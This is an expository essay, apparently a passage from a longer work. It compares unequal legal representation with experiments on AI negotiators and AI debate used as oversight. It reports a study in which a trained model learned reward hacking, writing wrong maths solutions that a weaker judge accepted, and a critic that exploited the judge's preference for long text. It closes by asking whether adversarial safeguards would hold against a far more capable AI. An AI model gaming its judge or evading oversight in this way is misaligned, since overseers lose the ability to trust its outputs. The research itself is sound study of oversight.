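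Even combined, partial help, active judges and AI drafting would leave the tenant to negotiate alone with the landlord's lawyer in the courthouse hallway. Many of these cases end in agreements, and a judge who questions witnesses well can't help a tenant who has already agreed to leave. Someone still has to tell the tenant whether the offer is good, which requires knowing what this judge would probably do if the tenant refused it.

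## Whether a better result for the weaker party is a more accurate one

Suppose the tenant with the broken heater owes $3,000 in rent, and the law allows $1,000 off for the months without heat. If the tenant has no lawyer and never mentions the heater, the court orders payment of the full $3,000. A lawyer who proves the defect reduces this to $2,000, which is both better for the tenant and correct. A very aggressive lawyer might pressure the landlord into accepting $500, which is even better for the tenant but further from the correct amount than $3,000 is.

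A "better" result can mean one that is more favorable to the weaker party, more correct in fact and law, or better for everyone affected, including landlords, taxpayers and tenants who never go to court. Most studies of eviction, debt, custody and pay disputes measure only how favorable the result was, because court records show who won but not who should have won.

A result can also be legally correct without matching what the parties owe each other. If a landlord's notice was defective, a judge may be right to dismiss the case even though the tenant owes all the rent.

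### What a change in results can reveal about errors

A lottery for lawyers gives some information about accuracy. Suppose a court would evict a tenant who has no lawyer, but would not evict the same tenant with one. If the law allows only one outcome on those facts, one of the two decisions must be wrong. Across many cases:

error rate with lawyers + error rate without lawyers ≥ share of cases in which a lawyer changes the result

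If lawyers change 20% of results, the court must be wrong in at least 10% of cases either with lawyers or without them. The size of the effect doesn't show which, so a large effect is evidence that the court makes mistakes but not that lawyers reduce them.

The formula also fails when the law allows more than one outcome, as it usually does when the parties bargain. In Memphis, a court could correctly enter a judgment for unpaid rent, or correctly dismiss the case after the assistance program had paid the landlord. A lawyer who got the tenant that money changed the facts of the case rather than correcting a mistake by the court. Similarly, a murder defendant's plea bargain and the longer sentence that might have followed a trial can both be lawful.

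### Cases in which the right answer is clearer

The Philadelphia divorce trial is the best randomized evidence on whether lawyers make results more accurate. Most participants clearly qualified for the divorce they wanted, and the lawyers' main effect was that more of them got it.

Audits of debt cases also provide evidence, because an auditor can check whether a court file contains the documents the law requires without knowing anything else about the debt. In the California audit by the Center for Responsible Lending, almost one in four default judgments lacked the minimum documents. Those judgments were legally wrong because the court should have refused them. But many of the defendants may have owed the money, and even a complete file can name the wrong person.

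For example, suppose a court enters 100 default judgments, 25 of them without the required documents, and 90% of the debts are genuine whether or not the file is complete. The court has made 25 legal errors and ordered about ten people to pay money they don't owe. The files are complete in seven or eight of those ten cases, so enforcing the document rule would protect only two or three people from paying money they don't owe. It would protect more if missing documents are a sign of a bad debt, which seems likely, but an audit of court files can't establish that. California's debt-buyer law spared some defendants from default judgments, but nobody knows how many of them owed nothing.

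In a study of custody cases, Kernic compared divorce files with police and court records of violence. The files omitted the violence much less often when the mother had a legal-aid lawyer. Judges in those cases had more of the relevant facts, which should usually help them decide correctly, though it doesn't prove that any particular custody order was right.

### The case against helping only one side

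The best-known argument that a lawyer for the weaker party could make decisions less accurate comes from *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the father jailed over unpaid child support. South Carolina's supreme court had ruled against him in *Price v. Turner*, reasoning that civil contempt, the procedure used to jail him, doesn't require all the safeguards of a criminal trial. The U.S. Supreme Court added an argument about fairness to the other parent.

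A lawyer for Turner would probably have made the judge consider whether he could pay. Turner said at the hearing that he had broken his back and applied for disability benefits, but the judge asked no follow-up questions and did not mark the line on the order form about ability to pay.

But Rebecca Rogers, the child's mother, had no lawyer either. The majority reasoned that a parent in her position may be unable to afford one, and that giving the other parent a free lawyer would create an "asymmetry of representation". It said this could delay payments to families who need them and make the proceedings "less fair overall" by increasing the risk of wrongly denying a family its support. The majority thus treated a mistaken ruling against the mother as an error too, rather than just as a drawback of protecting the father.

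The opinion contains no data on how often this would happen, but it is plausible, because when only one side had a lawyer, that side had an advantage in both Washington State's custody cases and New Jersey's pay disputes.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepted that the Court's approach was fair as far as it went, but asked what would happen if both parents had the help they needed. Helping both would avoid the asymmetry but require a second lawyer. The Court's concern about asymmetry also has little force when the opponent already has a lawyer, as in most evictions. The Court did not apply it to child support owed to the government, which made up about half of unpaid support nationally, according to figures the Court cited.

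### When opponents lead a judge to the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between self-interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact from the judge but can't pass off a false one as true. They found that competition is not generally enough if the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can be enough even for such a judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

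When two parties want opposite results, one of them always has a reason to stop the judge from making a mistake. That party can do so only if it knows the relevant fact and can prove it.

Suppose an eviction case depends on ten equally important facts, six favoring the tenant and four favoring the landlord, and the judge decides by counting the facts presented. If both sides present all their facts, the tenant correctly wins six to four. If the tenant can present only one fact, the landlord wins four to one. Nobody has lied, the judge has counted correctly, and the parties' interests are as opposed as before, but the court gets the case wrong because the tenant couldn't present the other five facts.

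The same example shows when helping one side improves accuracy. Assume that a party with a lawyer presents every helpful fact and a party without a lawyer presents only one. The party who ought to win always has six helpful facts, and the opponent has four.

| Who has a lawyer | Facts presented by the party who ought to win | Facts presented by the opponent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 4 | Correct |
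| Only the party who ought to win | 6 | 1 | Correct |
| Only the opponent | 1 | 4 | Wrong |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | Tie, so a coin toss |

Suppose that in 100 eviction cases every landlord has a lawyer, and tenants ought to win 40. If the tenants have no lawyers and win none, the court decides 60 cases correctly. If they have lawyers and win the 40 they should, it decides all 100 correctly.

Suppose neither parent has a lawyer in 100 child-support hearings, and the parent who owes money ought to win 40 of them. If the court decided by coin toss, that parent would win about 50, and the court would be right about half the time. If the parents who owe money then all got lawyers and won every hearing, the court would be right in only 40. Their wins would have risen by about 50, more than the tenants' wins did, but the court would have become less accurate.

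Whether the Court's worry is justified therefore also depends on which parent should usually win. If the parent who owes money should win 60 of the 100 hearings, giving only that parent a lawyer raises the number of correct decisions from 50 to 60. The opinion cites an estimate that parents with no reported income, or with $10,000 a year or less, owe 70% of all unpaid support, so many of these parents may have been unable to pay.

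This example is deliberately crude. Real lawyers differ in skill, some facts matter more than others, and a person without a lawyer may present most of a simple case. The example also assumes that the judge ignores whatever the parties leave out.

### What a skeptical judge can correct

A judge who considers the missing evidence can sometimes do better than one who only counts the facts presented. In the original example, the judge has heard four facts for the landlord and one for the tenant. Suppose the judge knows that there are ten relevant facts and that the landlord's lawyer would have presented any that helped. The five missing facts must then favor the tenant, who should win by six to four. Milgrom and Roberts found that when a judge is this well informed about the issues and the parties' interests, competition between the parties may be unnecessary. The landlord's evidence alone would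 be enough, because the judge could infer the rest from what the landlord left out.

The same skepticism does harm if the judge applies it to the tenant. A judge who assumes that anyone with good evidence would have produced it counts the five missing facts against the tenant, making the score nine to one. Skepticism helps only if the judge knows which party was able to present the missing facts, and a tenant who has no evidence can look just like one who has evidence but doesn't know how to present it.

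The judge may not know how many facts exist, either. Another tenant might have a weak case in which only five facts matter, one favoring the tenant and four favoring the landlord. That case looks the same to the judge as the first tenant's. If 30 of every 100 such tenants have strong cases and 70 have weak ones, a judge who can't distinguish them does best by ruling for the landlord every time, and is wrong in 30 cases. A judge who ruled for every tenant out of sympathy would be wrong in 70. To do better, the judge needs more evidence, which could come from a lawyer for the tenant or from the judge's own questions.

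People also tend not to be skeptical enough about withheld information. In theory, the seller of the best product on a market will disclose its quality, the seller of the next best will then disclose to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until buyers correctly treat silence as a sign of the worst quality. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this process, which economists call unraveling, in laboratory experiments. Receivers were too trusting about what senders had left out, so senders didn't always disclose. When participants learned after each round what had been withheld, their behavior slowly moved toward full disclosure. Judges seldom get such feedback, since a fact neither side presents usually stays unknown after the case ends.

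A skilled opponent can also exploit a judge's suspicion. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modeled a trial in which each party gathers evidence and chooses what to disclose, and a cross-examiner then tries to persuade the court that the other party withheld something. Without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination made the court's decisions worse. The model does not distinguish parties with lawyers from those without. But a nervous tenant who answers badly may seem to be hiding something, and a lawyer could prepare the tenant for those questions or give the tenant a chance to explain.

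### Laboratory comparisons with an investigating judge

If the parties can't be relied on to present enough evidence, the judge could investigate instead. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared the two systems in a model where the parties are better informed but an idealized investigating court is neutral. The adversarial court relies on the most favorable evidence from each side, while the investigating court averages the evidence it collects. Neither system was always better in the model.

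Unequal resources can make a court's decision less accurate. Suppose the correct rent reduction for a broken heater is $500, and inspectors' estimates are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. The landlord gets nine estimates and shows the court the lowest, which will be about $100 on average. The tenant also gets nine and shows the highest, about $900. A judge who picks the midpoint arrives at about $500 because the two biases cancel out. If the tenant can afford only one estimate, it averages $500 and the midpoint falls to $300. A judge who commissions a few estimates and averages them will arrive at about $500 over many cases, however little the tenant can spend. But a judge may not know which inspectors to ask or, unlike the tenant, that the heater is broken.

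An experiment that Block, Parker and colleagues published in 2000 tested how much the outcome depends on who knows what. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. In the adversarial version, two opposing parties controlled all the fact-finding, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the investigating version, the referee controlled the fact-finding, and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. The party who ought to lose, called "Mr. Wrong", always had a piece of information that would discredit his own case.

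When only the party who ought to lose knew about the hidden information, the investigating procedure brought out more of it and produced more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better when the party who ought to win had some idea of what the information was. Guerra and colleagues report which procedure did better in each case but not by how much.

In an eviction case, the discrediting information might be a payment that appears in the landlord's ledger but not in the claim. A tenant who doesn't know about the entry won't ask for the ledger, but an active judge might. A tenant who remembers sending a money order has a clue and a strong reason to pursue it. But in a real court, the tenant would also need to know how to demand the landlord's records, so a clue may be of little use without a lawyer. The experiment varied who had the information rather than how skillfully they could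 use it, so it is only indirect evidence about unequal representation.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that referees in the adversarial version were more inclined to divide the money equally when the decisive fact never came out under either procedure. These referees didn't draw sensible conclusions from what a well-informed party failed to show, though one theory had predicted that they would and would do better as a result. According to Guerra and colleagues, the investigating referees were more accurate in these cases.

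When a judge isn't sure who is right, splitting the difference rewards a party who hid the relevant fact, even though it can seem fair. If a defendant owes either $3,000 or nothing, an order to pay $1,500 is always wrong by $1,500. A judge who chose one of the two amounts and was right 70% of the time would be wrong by $900 on average.

Other experiments are more favorable to adversarial procedure. Guerra and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Thibaut and colleagues in which two people presented the facts to some decision-makers and one person presented them to others. Having two presenters reduced the effect of the decision-makers' initial bias. In a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved their listeners' decisions. Both studies had someone to present each side, which a court lacks when a tenant or debtor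 says almost nothing.

Guerra and colleagues' own experiment added the cost of litigation. A defendant chose whether to take care not to harm a plaintiff, the two tried to settle, and if they failed, each spent money to try to win. The party with the stronger case got a head start in the spending contest, to represent the effect of a judge's investigation. If the damages are 100 and the head start is 20, their equations predict that the party who ought to win does so 52% of the time and that the two sides spend 80 between them. With a head start of 80, the equations predict that this party wins 82% of the time and that total spending falls to 20.

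The results broadly matched the predictions. With a larger head start, participants spent less, careful defendants won more often and fewer cases settled. But the experiment gave the head start to the right party by design, which amounts to assuming that a judge's investigation points toward the truth. It therefore measured the effects of a reliable investigation and did not test how reliable investigating judges are.

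### Effects on tenants who never go to court

Even a perfectly accurate court can affect people who never appear in it. If lawyers make evictions slower and more expensive, landlords may raise rents for everyone. Collinson and colleagues studied whether New York City's program raised rents.

The study compared apartments listed on the rental website StreetEasy within 1,000 meters of either side of a ZIP code border, before and after one side got the program. Two blocks separated only by a ZIP code border are less likely to follow different trends than two whole neighborhoods, where one may be gentrifying, for instance. The main analysis left out apartments with features such as gyms, pools or doormen, which the program was less likely to affect.

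Listed rents on the side with the program rose relative to the other side, by about $6 to $17 a month in the first year and $22 to $38 in the second. The second-year figure was 0.9% to 1.6% of the average rent of $2,362. Rents on the two sides had moved together before the program, and the increase was larger where landlords had filed more evictions. It didn't come from a change in the kinds of apartments listed, at least in features such as size and number of bedrooms.

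Landlords didn't seem to become choosier, since the credit scores of people moving into the covered areas hardly changed. The number of condominiums rose slightly, which suggests that some apartments left the rental market. Complaints about poor conditions also rose a little, either because landlords neglected their buildings or because tenants became more willing to report problems.

Collinson and colleagues then estimated whether tenants as a whole gained or lost. They took the point of view of a tenant choosing an apartment, who will pay the higher rent but doesn't yet know whether they will face an eviction case.

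| Effect on the average tenant household | Per month |
|---|---|
| More time in the home and fewer eviction judgments | +$7.06 |
| Extra value because this help comes after a loss of income | +$2.08 |
| Higher rent | −$21.09 |
| Net effect | −$11.95 |

The benefits are small mainly because few tenants face eviction in a given year, and the program raised the share of those tenants who had lawyers by only 12.4 percentage points. But everyone who signs a lease at the new price pays the higher rent.

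The second row depends on how much tenants dislike risk and how little they can live on after a loss of income, but the net loss stays between $11.52 and $13.33 when those assumptions are changed. The size of the rent increase matters much more. The calculation uses the smallest of the second-year estimates, $21.92, and tenants would break even at an increase of roughly $9.50. Two of the four first-year estimates were below that break-even point. If rents rise most where evictions are most common, as they appear to in the data, the average loss grows to $33.20.

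The result also depends on the share of tenants who get lawyers. If the program raised that share by 25 percentage points instead of 12.4, the loss would shrink to $2.67, and at 50 points tenants would gain more than they lost on the smallest rent estimate. Both calculations assume that rents wouldn't rise further, but landlords facing four times as many tenants' lawyers would probably raise them.

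There are good reasons to doubt that the estimate applies to a full citywide program. Tenants who expected trouble paying may have moved to the covered side of a border, pushing up rents there, an effect that couldn't occur if the whole city were covered. Landlords might eventually maintain their buildings better if they expected to face lawyers in court. But they might also raise rents more if their competitors across the border were doing the same, and the estimate may miss conversions of apartments to condominiums, which take longer than two years. Collinson and colleagues discuss all these possibilities, and they found broadly similar rent increases in Connecticut's newer program. Landry, who used the same New York rollout, found no significant increase.

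Listed rents are also the rents landlords ask of new tenants, so the estimate is more relevant to people about to move than to those already settled. About half of New York's rental apartments have regulated rents, and a tenant who stays in one gets the legal protection without paying the full market increase.

Another objection is that the calculation leaves out relief from stress, the benefit Memphis tenants most often expected from a lawyer. That omission probably matters little, because those tenants valued everything a lawyer would do at an average of $691. Even if one in ten New York households faced an eviction case each year, and the program gave a lawyer to 12.4% of those facing a case, that value would average about 70 cents per month across all New York households.

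The estimate also excludes the effects on landlords and taxpayers. The city pays for the lawyers but may save money on homeless shelters and emergency rooms. Landlords' costs rose by at least $14 to $18 per tenant per month, by a rough calculation, and part of that increase came from legal fees and delays that did not benefit tenants.

Rents can rise even when courts become more accurate. If landlords had been winning cases they should have lost, correcting those mistakes would cost them money, and they would pass some of that cost on to tenants. Rents could also rise because of delays in cases that landlords would have won anyway, and rent data can't distinguish between these two causes.

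Abramson (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies*, reached a similar conclusion about rents with a model of the whole rental market. In the model, stronger protections against eviction left tenants worse off and less securely housed, while rental assistance helped them. The main reason was that tenants who fall behind on rent have often had a lasting loss of income. Making eviction harder then raises landlords' losses, and therefore rents, without restoring tenants' ability to pay. Rental assistance makes tenants less likely to fall behind.

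## Experiments with AI negotiators and debaters of unequal ability

A lottery can decide who gets a lawyer, but researchers can't rerun the same eviction case with a better lawyer on one side. With AI agents, they can come close to this by giving one side a stronger model, keeping everything else the same and repeating the contest hundreds of times. This avoids the selection problem that weakens most studies of lawyers.

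Most AI negotiation experiments vary the gap in ability between opponents, such as two agents haggling over a bicycle with no judge. Most debate experiments vary the gap between the debaters and the judge, so the debaters may be equally capable but both far more capable than the judge. A result about haggling may therefore not carry over to debate. A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer is at a disadvantage to an opponent, while the judge usually knows the law as well as the lawyer does.

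### A market run by AI agents

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic set up for 69 of its employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got a $100 budget and a Claude agent, which posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them.

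Four copies of the market ran at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees carried out those deals with real goods. Nobody in that market had a weaker agent, so the comparison between models comes mainly from the two mixed markets.

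People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus also got better prices. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. In a statistical model covering all four markets, having Opus earned a seller an estimated $2.68 more and saved a buyer an estimated $2.45. The median price was $12.

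Those last two estimates nearly cancel, so the expected price would change by only 23 cents if both sides upgraded from Haiku to Opus. Similarly, the average result of New Jersey's pay disputes barely changed when both sides used lawyers. But the statistical model assumes that the two effects add up, so it doesn't show whether an Opus buyer gains as much against an Opus seller as against a Haiku seller. It also covers only completed sales, and Anthropic warns that Opus agents may have done better partly by finding better opportunities.

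People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. After trading closed, participants saw their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced them. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

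The survey of 28 people may have been too small to detect a moderate preference, and a few dollars lost on second-hand goods are easy to overlook. But these participants could at least compare several outcomes side by side, whereas a tenant who settles with a landlord's lawyer sees only one settlement and can't tell what a better negotiator would have obtained.

The instructions participants gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, so people with more at stake might have written better instructions or watched the results more closely.

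### Simulated sales and contracts

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested larger gaps in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, negotiated with a copy of itself. The researchers then replaced one side with a weaker model, either GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models.

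| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's average discount | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | Baseline |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | About 1% to 2% higher |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% | About 7% to 14% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. One likely reason is that both sides could see the retail price. A buyer who pays it gives up only the 6% discount that a strong buyer would have got, but a strong buyer can push a weak seller's price down by much more. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but the percentages refer to the sale price. The share of profit lost would be larger, since the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. Real estate raised the average payment to about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties may account for much of the result.

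Some of the losses came from an agent's own mistakes rather than its opponent's skill. GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget in about 6% of cases, and the smallest Qwen model in this comparison did so in about 12%. Several models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

More capable models accept fewer contracts that lose money, according to Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. The lowest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Between models from the same company, the stronger one also took a larger share of the surplus, the total gain from the deal. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's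 share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

General ability predicted bargaining results less well when the models came from different companies. Qwen's top model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to top models from OpenAI and Google. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found something similar in simpler bargaining games in *The Illusion of Rationality*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of six models but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini bargained much worse than GPT-4.1, though the two have similar scores on general benchmarks.

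The agents' circumstances mattered even more in Liang and Xu's experiment. The prompts told each side how patient to be, and these instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the researchers could attribute to their design. That fits Galanter's argument that a litigant's position can matter apart from the quality of its lawyer, since a landlord can often wait longer than a tenant facing a move-out date.

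### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator can also be at a disadvantage because the opponent knows more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated car sales in which the two sides bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The same model played both roles, so the agents were equal in ability. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

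A good negotiator should benefit from such a list. For instance, a seller who learns that the buyer badly wants quick delivery can offer it in return for a higher price. The table shows the results of 100 trials of each kind, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a perfect deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
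| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. The seller did worse by 0.044, which could be due to chance because the margin of error is about 0.05, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The buyer gained almost nothing from being the only informed side.

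The agents had understood the information, since in their written reasoning they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early in the negotiation. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to please the buyer, conceding what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20% among informed agents.

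The San Mateo tenants whose valid defenses didn't save their homes may have had a similar difficulty in using what they had.

Two other experiments had conflicting results on how far the pattern extends. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that the less-informed side captured more of the surplus with all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), better-informed suppliers took more in some settings. That experiment is weaker evidence because it had only three runs per group and the two sides almost never reached agreement in one setting. The advantage of knowing less may disappear once developers train models specifically to bargain.

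### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Developers can use the judge's decisions as training rewards. If exposing a lie is easier than lying convincingly, the debater with the true answer should usually win, and training should make the systems more honest.

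Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the 2018 proposal for AI debate as a contest between two "equally-capable" systems in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Experimenters often ensure equal ability by using one model for both debaters. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the debaters in much of the experimental work have differed only in who speaks first.

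Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Consultancy resembles a debt case in which only the plaintiff appears, except that the judge can sometimes question the consultant. Earlier experiments found clearer benefits from debate when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see all the material, the second debater had less to add.

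### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

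The table shows how much debate improved the judges' scores compared with consultancy. The macro-F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct rulings in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
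|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, possibly chance | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, possibly chance | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the first three pairings, a critic might point to an input that made a program fail, and the judge would work through it. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge often just summarized the disagreement.

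Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds hardly changed the rulings. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit.

But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together. The experiment therefore can't show which one mattered more, or whether both just reflect better models, since the three successful pairings were also the most capable. It also can't show what happens when the proposer is much more capable than the critic. If the conditions are right, a critic weaker than the proposer could still be useful as long as it finds errors the judge would miss. But a more capable proposer might also make its errors harder for that critic to find.

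### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges in debates about ten technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. None of the 507 human participants were experts, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy in the consultancy group stayed about the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

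Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy when the researchers gave them no prior belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. Other models' accuracy changed little.

Carro and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt fully automated supervision. But most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate than the human participants did. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. When the judges started with a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy even further but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret, because an AI judge that sticks to an assigned belief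 may only be following instructions. They do show that whether debate helps or hurts can depend on which model is the judge.

### Debaters who are not equally persuasive

A debate can become lopsided even when one model plays both parts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a behavior known as reward hacking. The team then added a critic, played by the same model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution.

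The critic helped the judge keep telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the correct answers determined the rewards.

In early attempts, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. The judge favored longer text, and the critic learned to exploit this. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless training includes some such restriction. The proposer and critic had the same underlying ability, so the imbalance came from a weakness in the judge that the critic's role made easier to exploit.

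Experiments that pit different models against each other are rarer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is the closest, an earlier experiment by the same group that compared human and AI judges. Four models debated 145 questions of opinion, including moral dilemmas, before a single less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both positions, so an easier position couldn't explain a model's overall record. OpenAI's o3 had a win rate above 70%, while the other three models were close to 50% or below it.

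The stronger debater had a clear advantage, but the position it defended also mattered a lot. In the simultaneous debates on a given question, the judge picked the same position in about 85% of its rulings, whichever debater argued for it. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether o3's advantage would lead a judge to wrong conclusions.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) used debates to rank models rather than to find the truth. Six of seven AI judges ranked the four debaters in the same order, and the weakest judge couldn't tell them apart. A judge can therefore recognize the stronger debater without being the strongest model. But this helps the judge reach the right answer only if the stronger debater is defending it.

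Some evidence suggests that skilled persuaders depend less on being right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in one experiment, arguing for the true answer helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. Nobody argued against the persuader, so the result is more relevant to consultancy than to debate.

Debaters can also differ in computing power. Theorists have designed debates meant to protect an honest debater from a dishonest one with vastly more of it, but experiments that give opposing debaters different amounts are hard to find.

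### A simulated civil court

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, came closer to an ordinary lawsuit by building a simulated court in which AI agents play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge, using materials from real Chinese civil cases. The agents go through five stages: opening formalities, evidence, debate, final statements and judgment. Another AI system compares the simulated judgment with the real one and scores it on who is liable, how much they owe and other features.

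On 30 cases, the standard setup scored 5.47. The score rose to 5.82 when the researchers strengthened the plaintiff's side and fell to 4.91 when they strengthened the defendant's. They strengthened a side by changing its role configuration, which sets how the agent presents itself and argues, apparently without giving it a better model. The experiment therefore tested stronger presentation rather than a gap in general ability.

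Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge because the plaintiff's claims set out who should be liable and for what. Another possible explanation is that plaintiffs won most of the real cases. Strengthening the plaintiff would then usually move the simulated judgments closer to the real ones, and strengthening the defendant would do the opposite. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure similarity to the real judgment, not who won.

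The judge's ability affected the score about as much as the parties' presentation did. In a separate test with weaker parties, changing only the judge's model moved the score between 4.54 and 5.39, a range of 0.85. The scores with a stronger plaintiff and with a stronger defendant differed by 0.91. Telling the judge to be impatient lowered the standard score from 5.47 to 4.66, a larger drop than strengthening the defendant caused.

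None of these scores has a margin of error, and 30 cases is a small sample. The standard setup scored 5.19 on the full set of 100 cases, so the average depends noticeably on which cases are included. Kimi-K2.5 was both judge and evaluator in the standard setup, and it may have scored judgments too highly when their reasoning resembled its own. Even a perfect match with the real judgment wouldn't prove that the simulated court was right, because the real parties may have been unequal too.

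## Whether adversarial safeguards would hold against a far more capable AI

An adversarial safeguard is any check that relies on an opponent to expose errors or deception. Trials, challenges to an audit and debates between AI systems all work this way. The court research gives a reason to doubt such safeguards when one side is a far more capable AI system and the other is a person or a weaker AI system. The argument runs as follows:

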